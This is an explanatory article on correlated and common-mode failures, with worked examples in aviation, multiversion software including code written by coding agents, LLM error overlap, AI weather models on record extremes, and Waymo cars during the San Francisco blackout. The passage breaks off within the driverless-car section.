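# Correlated Failure of Automated Systems under Rare Conditions, Compared with Human Error in Traffic and Finance

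## What makes a failure common-mode?

A correlated failure occurs when several units of a system, whether machines or people, fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. Engineers have long studied the problem in nuclear plants and aircraft, where safety depends on a backup working after the main unit stops. It also affects other automated systems. When a thousand driverless cars run the same software, or a hundred banks price loans with the same formula, one flooded street or one nationwide fall in house prices may cause all of them to fail at once. People also fail together, as when drivers pile up in fog or bankers lend into the same bubble. We cannot tell from average error rates alone whether automated systems or people are worse, because two fleets with the same average can differ greatly in how often their units fail together.

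Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 breaks down on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. In a second fleet of the same size, all the cars break down together on one day in 1,000 and none on the other 999. Both fleets average one failure a day. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the daily number of failures varies around that average, is √(1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 1, for the first fleet and √(1,000² × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32, for the second.

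The fleets differ in the tail, the rare, extreme end of the range of outcomes, and this matters most to whoever has to clear the road. An operator with five tow trucks can cope with the first fleet on all but about one day in 1,700, and will see ten or more breakdowns on roughly one day in nine million. With the second fleet, the trucks stand idle for years, and then a thousand cars break down in one morning. Past performance is also a poor guide to this risk. The second fleet has about a 69% chance of going a year without a failure, so an inspector could see 365,000 car-days without a breakdown and conclude that its cars were far better than those of the first fleet, which would have broken down about 365 times.

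Real fleets fall somewhere between the two, and even a small departure from independence can cause trouble. If any two cars have failures with correlation ρ, the variance of the daily count is np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of cars and p is the chance that any one of them fails. A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in a single pair of cars, but across 1,000 cars it is multiplied by 999 and raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 3.3.

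### Terms

Two units have correlated failures when the probability that both fail exceeds the product of their separate probabilities of failing. This correlation does not by itself explain why they fail together. In a *common-cause failure*, the failures trace back to one shared cause. If a river floods an underground car park, and one car loses its battery while another loses its brakes, the flood is the common cause of two different failures. A *common-mode failure* is a common-cause failure in which the units also fail in the same way, as they would if every car in a fleet mistook deep standing water for wet road and drove in. Engineers often use the two terms loosely, but the distinction matters because comparing units with one another is a standard way to catch a fault. If three instruments all give the same wrong reading, comparing them will not reveal the fault.

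In a *cascade*, one unit's failure causes the next. For example, when a car stops in fog and the car behind hits it, the second car need not be defective or have anything in common with the first. In a *systemic collapse*, a whole system, such as a road network or a credit market, stops working. If one software fault stalls a few hundred driverless taxis, that is a common-mode failure, but it is a systemic collapse only if the city's traffic also stops working.

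A *rare environmental condition* is an infrequent state of the surroundings that many units meet at once, such as extreme weather, a flood or a blackout. In finance the surroundings are the market, so the equivalent is a market-wide shock, such as when house prices fall across a country or buyers vanish for an entire class of assets. A condition can be rare for one unit but routine for the fleet. For example, a pilot might meet a particular kind of icing once in a career, while the airline meets it every year. A condition can also be rare only in the data that designers had.

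A common-mode failure requires a weakness that the units share, a condition that triggers it, and simultaneous exposure of the units to that condition. The weakness may lie in a component, a piece of software, a training dataset, a support service or, for people, in what a whole profession has learned or failed to learn. The most direct source of a shared weakness is *monoculture*, the use of one model, dataset or component by many separate decision-makers. Without the triggering condition, a shared weakness can go unnoticed for years. If the condition arrives but the units have different weaknesses, only some of them fail. If the units meet the condition one at a time, over months, they fail in separate incidents, and the operator has a chance to repair the remaining units after the first one.

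### The beta-factor model

Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, such as installing two pumps where one would do. If each pump fails on one demand in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. Nuclear reliability engineers, who depend on backup pumps and generators to cool reactors, had reason to doubt that calculation, and the beta-factor model is their simplest correction to it.

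The model splits a unit's failure probability p in two. A share β comes from causes that also strike the backup, and the remaining share, 1 − β, comes from causes peculiar to the unit. Two identical units can then both fail in either of two ways. A shared cause can strike them, with probability βp, or each can fail privately at the same time, with probability [(1 − β)p]². Adding the two gives a close approximation:

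P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the shared part is 0.00005 and the coincidental part about 0.0000009. The pair therefore fails roughly fifty times as often as the one in a million expected if all failures were independent, even though 95% of each pump's failures are. Adding a third unit widens this gap.

| Identical units | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.05 |
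|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.000051 |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.000050 |

The third pump makes the system a thousand times safer if failures are independent, but only about 2% safer if β = 0.05. Making each pump ten times as reliable, with the same β, cuts the joint failure rate about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold under independence. Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.01 with the original pumps cuts it by a factor of between four and five. As a rule of thumb, shared causes dominate once β is larger than p, so the more reliable each unit is, the less dependence it takes for shared causes to account for most joint failures. The two fleets of cars are at the ends of the scale, with β = 0 and β = 1.

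The model is crude in ways that matter. A shared cause takes out every unit, so there is no room for one that disables two pumps out of three. Nothing in the formula explains where β comes from, and engineers have to estimate it from records in which joint failures are few. Most seriously for rare conditions, β is an average over very different circumstances. Two sensors on the same aircraft may share almost none of their failures in clear air and almost all of them inside a cloud of ice. An engineer who measured β mainly in clear air would get a small number and take comfort from it. (How unevenly difficulty is spread over the cases a system meets turns out to explain a good deal about coincident failure, even between systems built separately.)

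### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes in which oncoming air builds up pressure. The A330 has three, so that its computers can compare the readings and discard one that differs from the other two.

According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigator, the sequence began when ice crystals obstructed the probes and the measured speeds no longer agreed. In the wording quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the disagreement was "likely" the result of the ice. Comparing three readings can identify a bad one if the other two are good. If two or three are bad, the comparison can show that something is wrong, but not which reading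 to trust. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls reverted to "alternate law", a fallback mode with fewer automatic protections, in which the computers no longer prevent a stall.

The condition was a concentration of ice crystals at cruising altitude, and the shared weakness was the probes' susceptibility to it. All three probes were exposed at the same time because they sit close together on the aircraft and meet the same air. Having three probes protected well against a manufacturing defect or a bird strike affecting one of them, but it offered little more protection against ice crystals than a single probe would have.

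People were part of the cascade that followed. The captain was on his rest break and two copilots had the controls. The BEA investigators listed control inputs that destabilised the flight path, the crew's failure to connect the missing speed readings with the procedure for that fault, and their late recognition that the aircraft had left its path. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that experts told a Paris appeal court the central error was the pilots putting the aircraft into a climb, which led to a stall. About four and a half minutes passed between the icing and the impact. The ice alone does not account for the deaths, because the disagreement between the speeds was temporary and an A330 can still fly without reliable speed readings.

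The crew's share of the blame is still disputed. The BEA does not apportion blame, as its report states at the front. In May 2026 the appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal and holding the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". According to ETV Bharat, the judges accepted that the pilots may have made errors but found that nobody had prepared them well enough for such a complex failure; they faulted Airbus for underestimating the sensor problems and Air France for inadequate training. Airbus has pointed to erratic behaviour by the crew and announced an appeal to France's highest court, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026).

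If the court's view stands, the human part of the failure should be classified differently. A lapse peculiar to two tired men at night would be an independent error that other crews would probably not repeat. A gap in an airline's training, like a probe that clogs, is a shared weakness, because it affects every crew that went through the same training. *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (MercoPress, 2026) records that after the crash airlines reinforced pilot training and replaced the speed sensors on similar fleets, which suggests that the industry took both weaknesses seriously. Airlines had time to do so because aircraft across the fleet met ice crystals at different times, even though the probes on any one A330 were exposed simultaneously. Earlier incidents had also given warning, and CNA notes that prosecutors alleged a failure to follow up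 on them.

Redundancy can also fail when only one sensor unit is at fault. In October 2008 an A330 flying as Qantas Flight 72 pitched violently downwards over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. One of its three air-data units had produced spikes of false data about the angle at which the wings met the air. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart were enough to make the flight-control computers register a stall and push the nose down, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article by Belgium's space-weather centre, SIDC, that describes the Australian investigation. The shared weakness was in the software routine that the computers used to filter this data. It was part of the A330 and A340 design, and Airbus rewrote the routine to fix it.

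### The A320 grounding of November 2025

Software again came under suspicion after a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark on 30 October 2025 dropped its nose while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air. It lost about 100 feet, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to US National Transportation Safety Board findings reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search tool. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French investigation agency BEA, gives the duration as four to five seconds and adds that the upset probably happened during a switchover between ELACs, the elevator and aileron computers that turn commands from the pilot or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces on the tail and wings.

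On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that a significant number of A320-family aircraft in service might be affected. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) gives the number as about 6,000. European and American regulators issued emergency orders the same day. Airlines had to replace L104, the suspect version of the ELAC, with the earlier L103+ before an aircraft's next flight. The only exception was a flight without passengers to a place where mechanics could do the work.

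Airbus had in mind a single-event upset, in which a high-energy particle passes through a chip and flips one bit of stored data from 0 to 1 or the reverse. Aircraft designers have known about this for decades and do not expect to prevent it. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains the standard defence, in which three channels perform the same calculation and a voter takes the majority result, so a flip in one channel is outvoted. Designers can also add protection inside the software. On the landing-gear system of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of every critical value and restored a corrupted one from the other two. He suspects, but says he is only guessing, that L104 introduced a function that lacked such copies and that the other channels did not cross-check.

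If he is right, the new function bypassed a voting scheme that had no fault of its own, and every aircraft with L104 would have the same vulnerability. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) was more cautious. In July 2026, its *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still described the ELAC malfunction as a "possible contributing factor", based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. The agency was concerned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft beyond its structural limits.

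The condition that triggered the failure is less certain than the weakness. Airbus named solar radiation, but SIDC scientists note that no solar proton event was in progress on 30 October and consider a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. Nautilus' *Extreme Space Weather Could Delay Your Next Flight* cites work at the University of Surrey and links the upset to the solar activity behind the auroras of late 2025. The SIDC's explanation is more convincing because it relies on conditions that day, and the season's great solar storm came nearly two weeks later, on 11 and 12 November. Passengers who are suing JetBlue and Airbus reject the radiation explanation. They allege, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot glitch during ELAC switchovers, and their lawyers stress that the French notice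 mentions a switchover but not radiation. The two explanations are compatible, though, because a flipped bit might cause trouble during a switchover or cause the switchover itself. The French notice is also based on preliminary data.

The risk to the fleet depends heavily on whether the particle came from the sun or from deep space. Cosmic rays arrive all the time and strike individual computers at scattered times, so 6,000 aircraft with the same weakness would fail one by one, like the first fleet of cars. A solar storm raises the rate of upsets for thousands of aircraft in the same few hours. During the November storm, SIDC reports, radiation at cruising altitude reached nearly ten times its normal level, and the rate of upsets may have peaked at around 60 an hour for each gigabyte of memory. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte would have a flipped bit about every 17 hours, and a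 thousand such computers in the air together would have about one a minute between them. Nearly all of those flips would be harmless. But the storm exposed many aircraft at once, as a common-mode failure requires, and it came more than two weeks before the recall, when many aircraft presumably already had L104. The regulators cite only the JetBlue flight as the reason for their orders, which is mild evidence that the weakness was hard to trigger even in a storm, though nobody has published how many of the exposed aircraft were flying at high latitudes at the time.

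People played almost no part in the upset itself. The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the dive, whereas on Air France 447 it had disconnected and left two surprised pilots to control the aircraft. The people who specified, checked and distributed L104 had played their part earlier. They apparently meant to make the aircraft safer, since FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* connects the grounding to an update intended to protect against loss of control in flight. Airlines tend to install safety improvements on every aircraft they have.

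The correlation also came later, from the decision to ground aircraft. Only one aircraft is known to have pitched down, but regulators grounded about half the world's A320-family fleet at once as a precaution, while the cause was still only suspected. This was practical because the repair was quick. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft it covered might need the change, at three hours of labour each. By 1 December, according to SIDC, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide were still waiting for the repair.

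## Why do separately built systems fail on the same cases?

Every A320 that carried L104 had the same weakness because they all ran the same program. Engineers can try to avoid this with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs for the same job, and the system runs all of them on every input and takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways ran two for the signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Engineers use multiple programs for the same reason they install backup pumps. If the programs fail independently, two will seldom fail on the same input.

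Teams can work independently and share no components, yet still produce programs that fail together, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

### Uneven difficulty

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a mathematical model of why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Of all the programs that competent teams might write from a given specification, a share θ(x) fails on input x. This share is called the input's difficulty. Its average over the inputs that arise in use is p, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input.

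Now pick two programs independently. On one particular input they both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). To get the chance over all inputs, we average that square, writing E for the average and Var for the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The last step follows from the definition of variance. Variance is never negative, so unless all inputs are equally hard, the pair fails together more often than the p² expected if their failures were independent.

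Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy, with a failure probability θ of 0.001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.5. The average failure probability p is then 0.00599. If the two programs' failures were statistically independent, both would fail on a random input with probability p², or about 0.000036. The actual probability is E[θ²], or about 0.0025, which is about 70 times as high. When one program fails on an input, the other also fails 42% of the time. An engineer who fitted the beta-factor model to these programs would estimate β at about 0.42, even though the teams had only the problem in common.

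Taking a majority vote of three programs lowers the overall failure rate only from 0.0060 to 0.0050. If the programs failed independently, it would lower the rate 56-fold. Voting doesn't help on a hard input because each program has an even chance of failing, so the majority also has an even chance of being wrong. On inputs that most programs get wrong, voting raises the failure rate. For example, when each program has a 70% chance of failing (θ = 0.7), the majority is wrong 78% of the time. A rare condition that no team prepared for is an input of this kind. Such a case may be simple, but θ is still high because nobody thought of it.

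Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. If methods A and B have their own difficulties for each input, the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the numbers above stay the same but each method has its own hard 1% of inputs, with no overlap, the programs fail together on about 11 inputs in a million, compared with 36 under independence and 2,500 when the same inputs are hard for both methods. This advantage disappears once the methods share even one in a hundred of their hard inputs.

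These formulas describe the average pair of programs, but a buyer needs to know how reliable one specific pair will be, and that pair may be much better or worse than average. *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) addresses this question. The formulas also don't specify how unevenly difficulty is spread in real software, which only an experiment can determine.

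### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Given simulated radar echoes, the program checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor, producing 241 true-or-false results. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program.

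Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Any discrepancy in the 241 results counted as a failure. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and they estimated that a million such events would occur in about twenty years of operation.

The 27 separately built programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average was 702 failures per million inputs, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. The excess is around a hundred standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance. On two inputs, eight of the programs failed at once.

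Programs written in different places still failed on the same inputs. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, we would expect them to share less than one failure.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some of the faults found in only one program were slips, such as a mistyped array index that made one program fail 1,297 times. The shared faults tended to be misconceptions. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot about 180°. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. In a questionnaire,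 the student programmers also gave similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest, as we would expect if difficulty depends mostly on the problem rather than the programmer.

Knight and Leveson also raised the possibility that compilers and testing catch the faults unique to one program and leave the shared ones. If so, careful testing would make each program more reliable but make the remaining failures more alike across programs.

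### The objections

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had imposed no common development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that such a short specification left little room for variety. They also had a rival experiment, in which teams at UCLA had written six programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

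In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA researchers had counted faults but never tested whether failures coincided. Two unrelated faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as had happened among Knight and Leveson's own 27 programs. They also noted that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms in detail, so it left less room for variety than their own short one. Testing at UCLA after acceptance revealed five more faults, and again one pair was identical. One identical pair among five faults is a much higher proportion than one among 82, which fits the idea that testing first removes faults found in only one program, although the numbers are tiny.

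The critics' case that a better method would have made the programs fail independently is weak. A group led by Eckhardt at NASA, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities. The programs were written by a method close to the one at UCLA, and the group again had to reject the hypothesis that they failed independently.

Mark Joseph, another critic, had a better point about what counts as failure. Three programs that fail on the same input may give three different wrong answers, and the voter can then at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has also failed. Which view is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. A railway can do so by turning its signals red, but an aircraft needs its flight controls throughout the flight.

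Voting still worked fairly well despite the shared failures. The average program failed on 0.0007 of the inputs, while the average trio, deciding by majority, failed on 0.00004. That rate is 15 to 20 times lower, though independent failures would have brought it down to about one in a million. The experiment therefore counts against extreme claims for voting but not modest ones. Extreme claims matter in aviation, where regulators define an "extremely improbable" failure as one that happens no more than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. A single machine would have to run for more than 100,000 years before even one such failure could be expected.

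It is less clear how far the result applies to deployed systems. The students wrote small programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson restricted their conclusion to the problem they had used. Professionals would not necessarily have shared fewer mistakes, however, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same ones as the others.

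### Programs written by coding agents

The cost of hiring several teams kept N-version programming rare for decades. Coding agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them run and correct their own code, have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the original launch-interceptor specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, using 23 models and Pascal, Python and Rust. Forty-eight of the combinations produced a program that passed 200 tests, and the study ran these programs on a million random inputs.

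| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the average program, per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Failures of the average voting trio, per million inputs | about 40 | 131 |

Again the failures were far from independent. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 81 of those 121 pairs, the programs were written in different languages.

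Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points and checked its size. If the points form an obtuse triangle, however, they also fit inside a smaller circle whose diameter is the triangle's longest side. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the main error was in the programs' geometry. They did find a real ambiguity in the specification, about how to compare angles very close to a threshold, but it affected fewer programs.

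In the table, the agents' joint failures exceeded the expected number by a factor of 3.7, compared with ten for the students. This difference is weak evidence that agents fail more independently, because it is mostly the effect of one program that failed 10,469 times. Chance overlaps with that program account for about three-quarters of the agents' 115 joint failures expected under independence.

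The voting results are a better guide, and they support the opposite conclusion. The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', yet the average trio of them failed about three times as often as the average trio of student programs. No trio failed on more than 419 inputs, so voting removed nearly all the errors unique to one program, including those of the worst program, but it could not remove a mistake that two of the three shared. The comparison is rough, because Knight and Leveson chose inputs to resemble real operation while Ron and colleagues drew theirs uniformly.

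Ron and colleagues are more optimistic, and regard their results as the best evidence yet that N-version programming with agents is worth doing. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. On average it is worth doing, at least for this specification, but voting could not improve on the 27 single programs that never failed. The specification has also been public for forty years, so the models may have trained on earlier attempts at it, including the faulty ones.

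In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. After discarding solutions that failed three basic tests, they checked whether pairs of solutions to the same problem failed on the same further tests. Their failures overlapped significantly more than expected by chance in about 66% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem permits.

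Their average score for overlap rose more sharply, from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases, and they conclude that failures become more alike under challenging conditions. Part of that rise comes from how the score is calculated. Two programs with identical failures on T tests score √(T − 1), which is 3 for the ten ordinary tests per problem and about 4.4 for the average of 20.6 edge cases. Relative to these maximums, the overlap rose from about 68% to about 77%. So edge cases seem to make failures more alike, as we would expect of rare conditions, but the effect is smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

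Combining five solutions by vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share was 24%. Mixing languages helped a little, and varying the prompt barely helped. The most reliable pair of models reached 0.97, but its better model scored 0.98 alone. A buyer may therefore do better with one excellent program than with a combination of several good ones.

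Nogueira and colleagues measured independence against a baseline that treats all tests of one type as equally hard. The shortfall they found therefore includes the effect of uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, and does not separate it from the effect of habits that the models share. To distinguish the two, they inspected about 650 faulty solutions by hand. In one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, yet most of them mistakenly relied on totals such as the dimensions of a grid and ignored how the values were arranged in it. These failures had a common cause but not a common mode, so an engineer who looked only at which tests failed would have thought the programs more varied than they were.

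Nogueira and colleagues think contest problems are a best case for independent failures because they are short and have one right answer, while real projects add ambiguous requirements that can mislead every team in the same way. They also excluded 824 problems as too difficult, and voting is most likely to do harm on those problems. However, they did not test the largest models, and the stronger models in their sample had failures that were less like those of other models.

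### The same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions easily show whether models that fail on the same case also fail in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 71 language models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

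Random choice is a low baseline because question writers usually make some wrong options more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Without a comparable figure for people, we cannot say how much of the agreement is specific to language models.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 7 to 8 percentage points more often if they had the same underlying architecture, and nearly 7 points more often if they came from the same company. On Helm, being from the same company added only about 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The regression that Kim and colleagues report implies that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same answer about 52% of the time if each is one standard deviation below average in accuracy, and about 74% of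 the time if each is one standard deviation above. Some pairs gave nearly identical wrong answers for no known reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection.

If better models make more similar mistakes, buying from several leading suppliers gives less protection than it appears to. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse for programs, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues checked whether two models' wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong. Nogueira and colleagues looked at which tests a program failed, regardless of what wrong output it produced. Two excellent models might rarely be wrong on the same question, yet nearly always give the same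 wrong answer when they are, especially if the questions they still miss contain a trap or an error in the answer key.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market to see how this agreement might affect applicants. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings of 20 firms were independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. A real market has more kinds of job, and some of those 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject. Even so, the simulation shows that firms can use a variety of models without getting independent rankings.

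Forecasts are a harder case, because there is no list of wrong options to steer models toward the same answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

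That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. All the models face the same outcome, so their errors are correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. If two people picked probabilities uniformly at random for questions of which half turned out to be true, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. The comparison with human forecasters only works if the earlier researchers calculated their figure in the same way on similar questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by between 7 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common bias.

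Spiro also tested whether the models' bias passes to people who consult them. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT was launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from just before the launch with those from about three months later. The forecasts had moved slightly towards what the models would predict, but they had also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining shift towards the models' predictions was too small to distinguish from zero.

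This is weak reassurance, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and few forecasters can have started using language models routinely within three months. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their community forecast was much more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to one. Spiro also found that, even before ChatGPT existed, the community's errors across five subject areas resembled the models' errors. With only five subject areas, this is no more than a hint, but it fits his suggestion that the models learned their biases from people. If they did, a person checking a model would sometimes miss its errors for the same reason that a second model does.

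### One historical record

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a public reconstruction of the world's past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A storm stronger than any in that record is missing from the training data of every model that relies on it. The overlap between language models is harder to determine, because their training text is so large, and so often secret, that nobody outside the companies can say exactly what two models have in common.

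In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (*PNAS*, 2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the effect of such a gap. They trained several copies of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. One copy had the full record. For another, they removed all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest classes. For others, they removed only those in the North Atlantic or only those in the western Pacific. They then used each copy to forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

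All the copies forecast everyday global weather about equally well, so an inspector comparing their average errors would have had no reason to prefer one. But the copy trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately. It had not learned from weaker storms how strong a storm can become. Copies trained without the strong cyclones of a single ocean did better and had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Systems may therefore be able to handle a condition that is new to one region if the shared record contains it somewhere else.

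This is a cleaner experiment than any of those on language models, because Sun and colleagues controlled what the model had seen. But they used only one design, and different designs trained on the same record could in principle extrapolate differently. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on that. It compares three AI models from separate developers, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with the European Centre's conventional model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. AI models often match or beat conventional forecasts on ordinary weather, but the conventional model was more accurate on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones, and their errors grew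 the further an event exceeded the old record.

The three separately built models erred in the same direction on the same kind of event. This is close to a common-mode failure, although the comparison covers average errors and does not give the odds that all three miss a particular heatwave. A forecaster who averaged them would still underestimate how extreme the event would be. Adding the physics-based model should help more than adding a fourth AI model, because its accuracy on records depends less on past examples of similar events. This is the kind of difference in method that Littlewood and Miller had in mind, but the two kinds of model are not fully independent. The European Centre produces ERA5 by combining past observations with its own physics-based model, so errors in that model can enter the AI models through their training data.

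## How have driverless cars failed together?

The cars in a driverless taxi fleet run the same software and rely on the same staff when the software needs help. Two fleets have stalled on a large scale. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco left many cars belonging to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at traffic lights that had lost power. On 31 March 2026, at least a hundred cars belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Waymo's cars also had trouble with floodwater in several American cities during 2026, though only a few cars were affected at a time.

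### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a PG&E substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The most detailed account of what the cars did is Waymo's filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission, which had asked the company for an explanation (Waymo, 2026). Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent at least some time driving in the blacked-out area.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to do. In some cases the software also sends a request to remote staff, who confirm that the car can safely cross. They don't steer the car, but it waits until one of them answers, which normally happens quickly.

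Some traffic lights went dark as early as noon, and for several hours the cars crossed the affected junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 PM Waymo began calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had also lost power. At about 5 PM the cars' requests for confirmation began to rise far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and hurried to park the cars or return them to the depot. Service resumed the next day, except in places that still had no power.

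Waymo does not explain why the requests rose five hours after the first lights failed. The sun set a few minutes before 5 PM that day, so nightfall may have made unlit junctions harder for the software to judge. Traffic may also have worsened over the afternoon.

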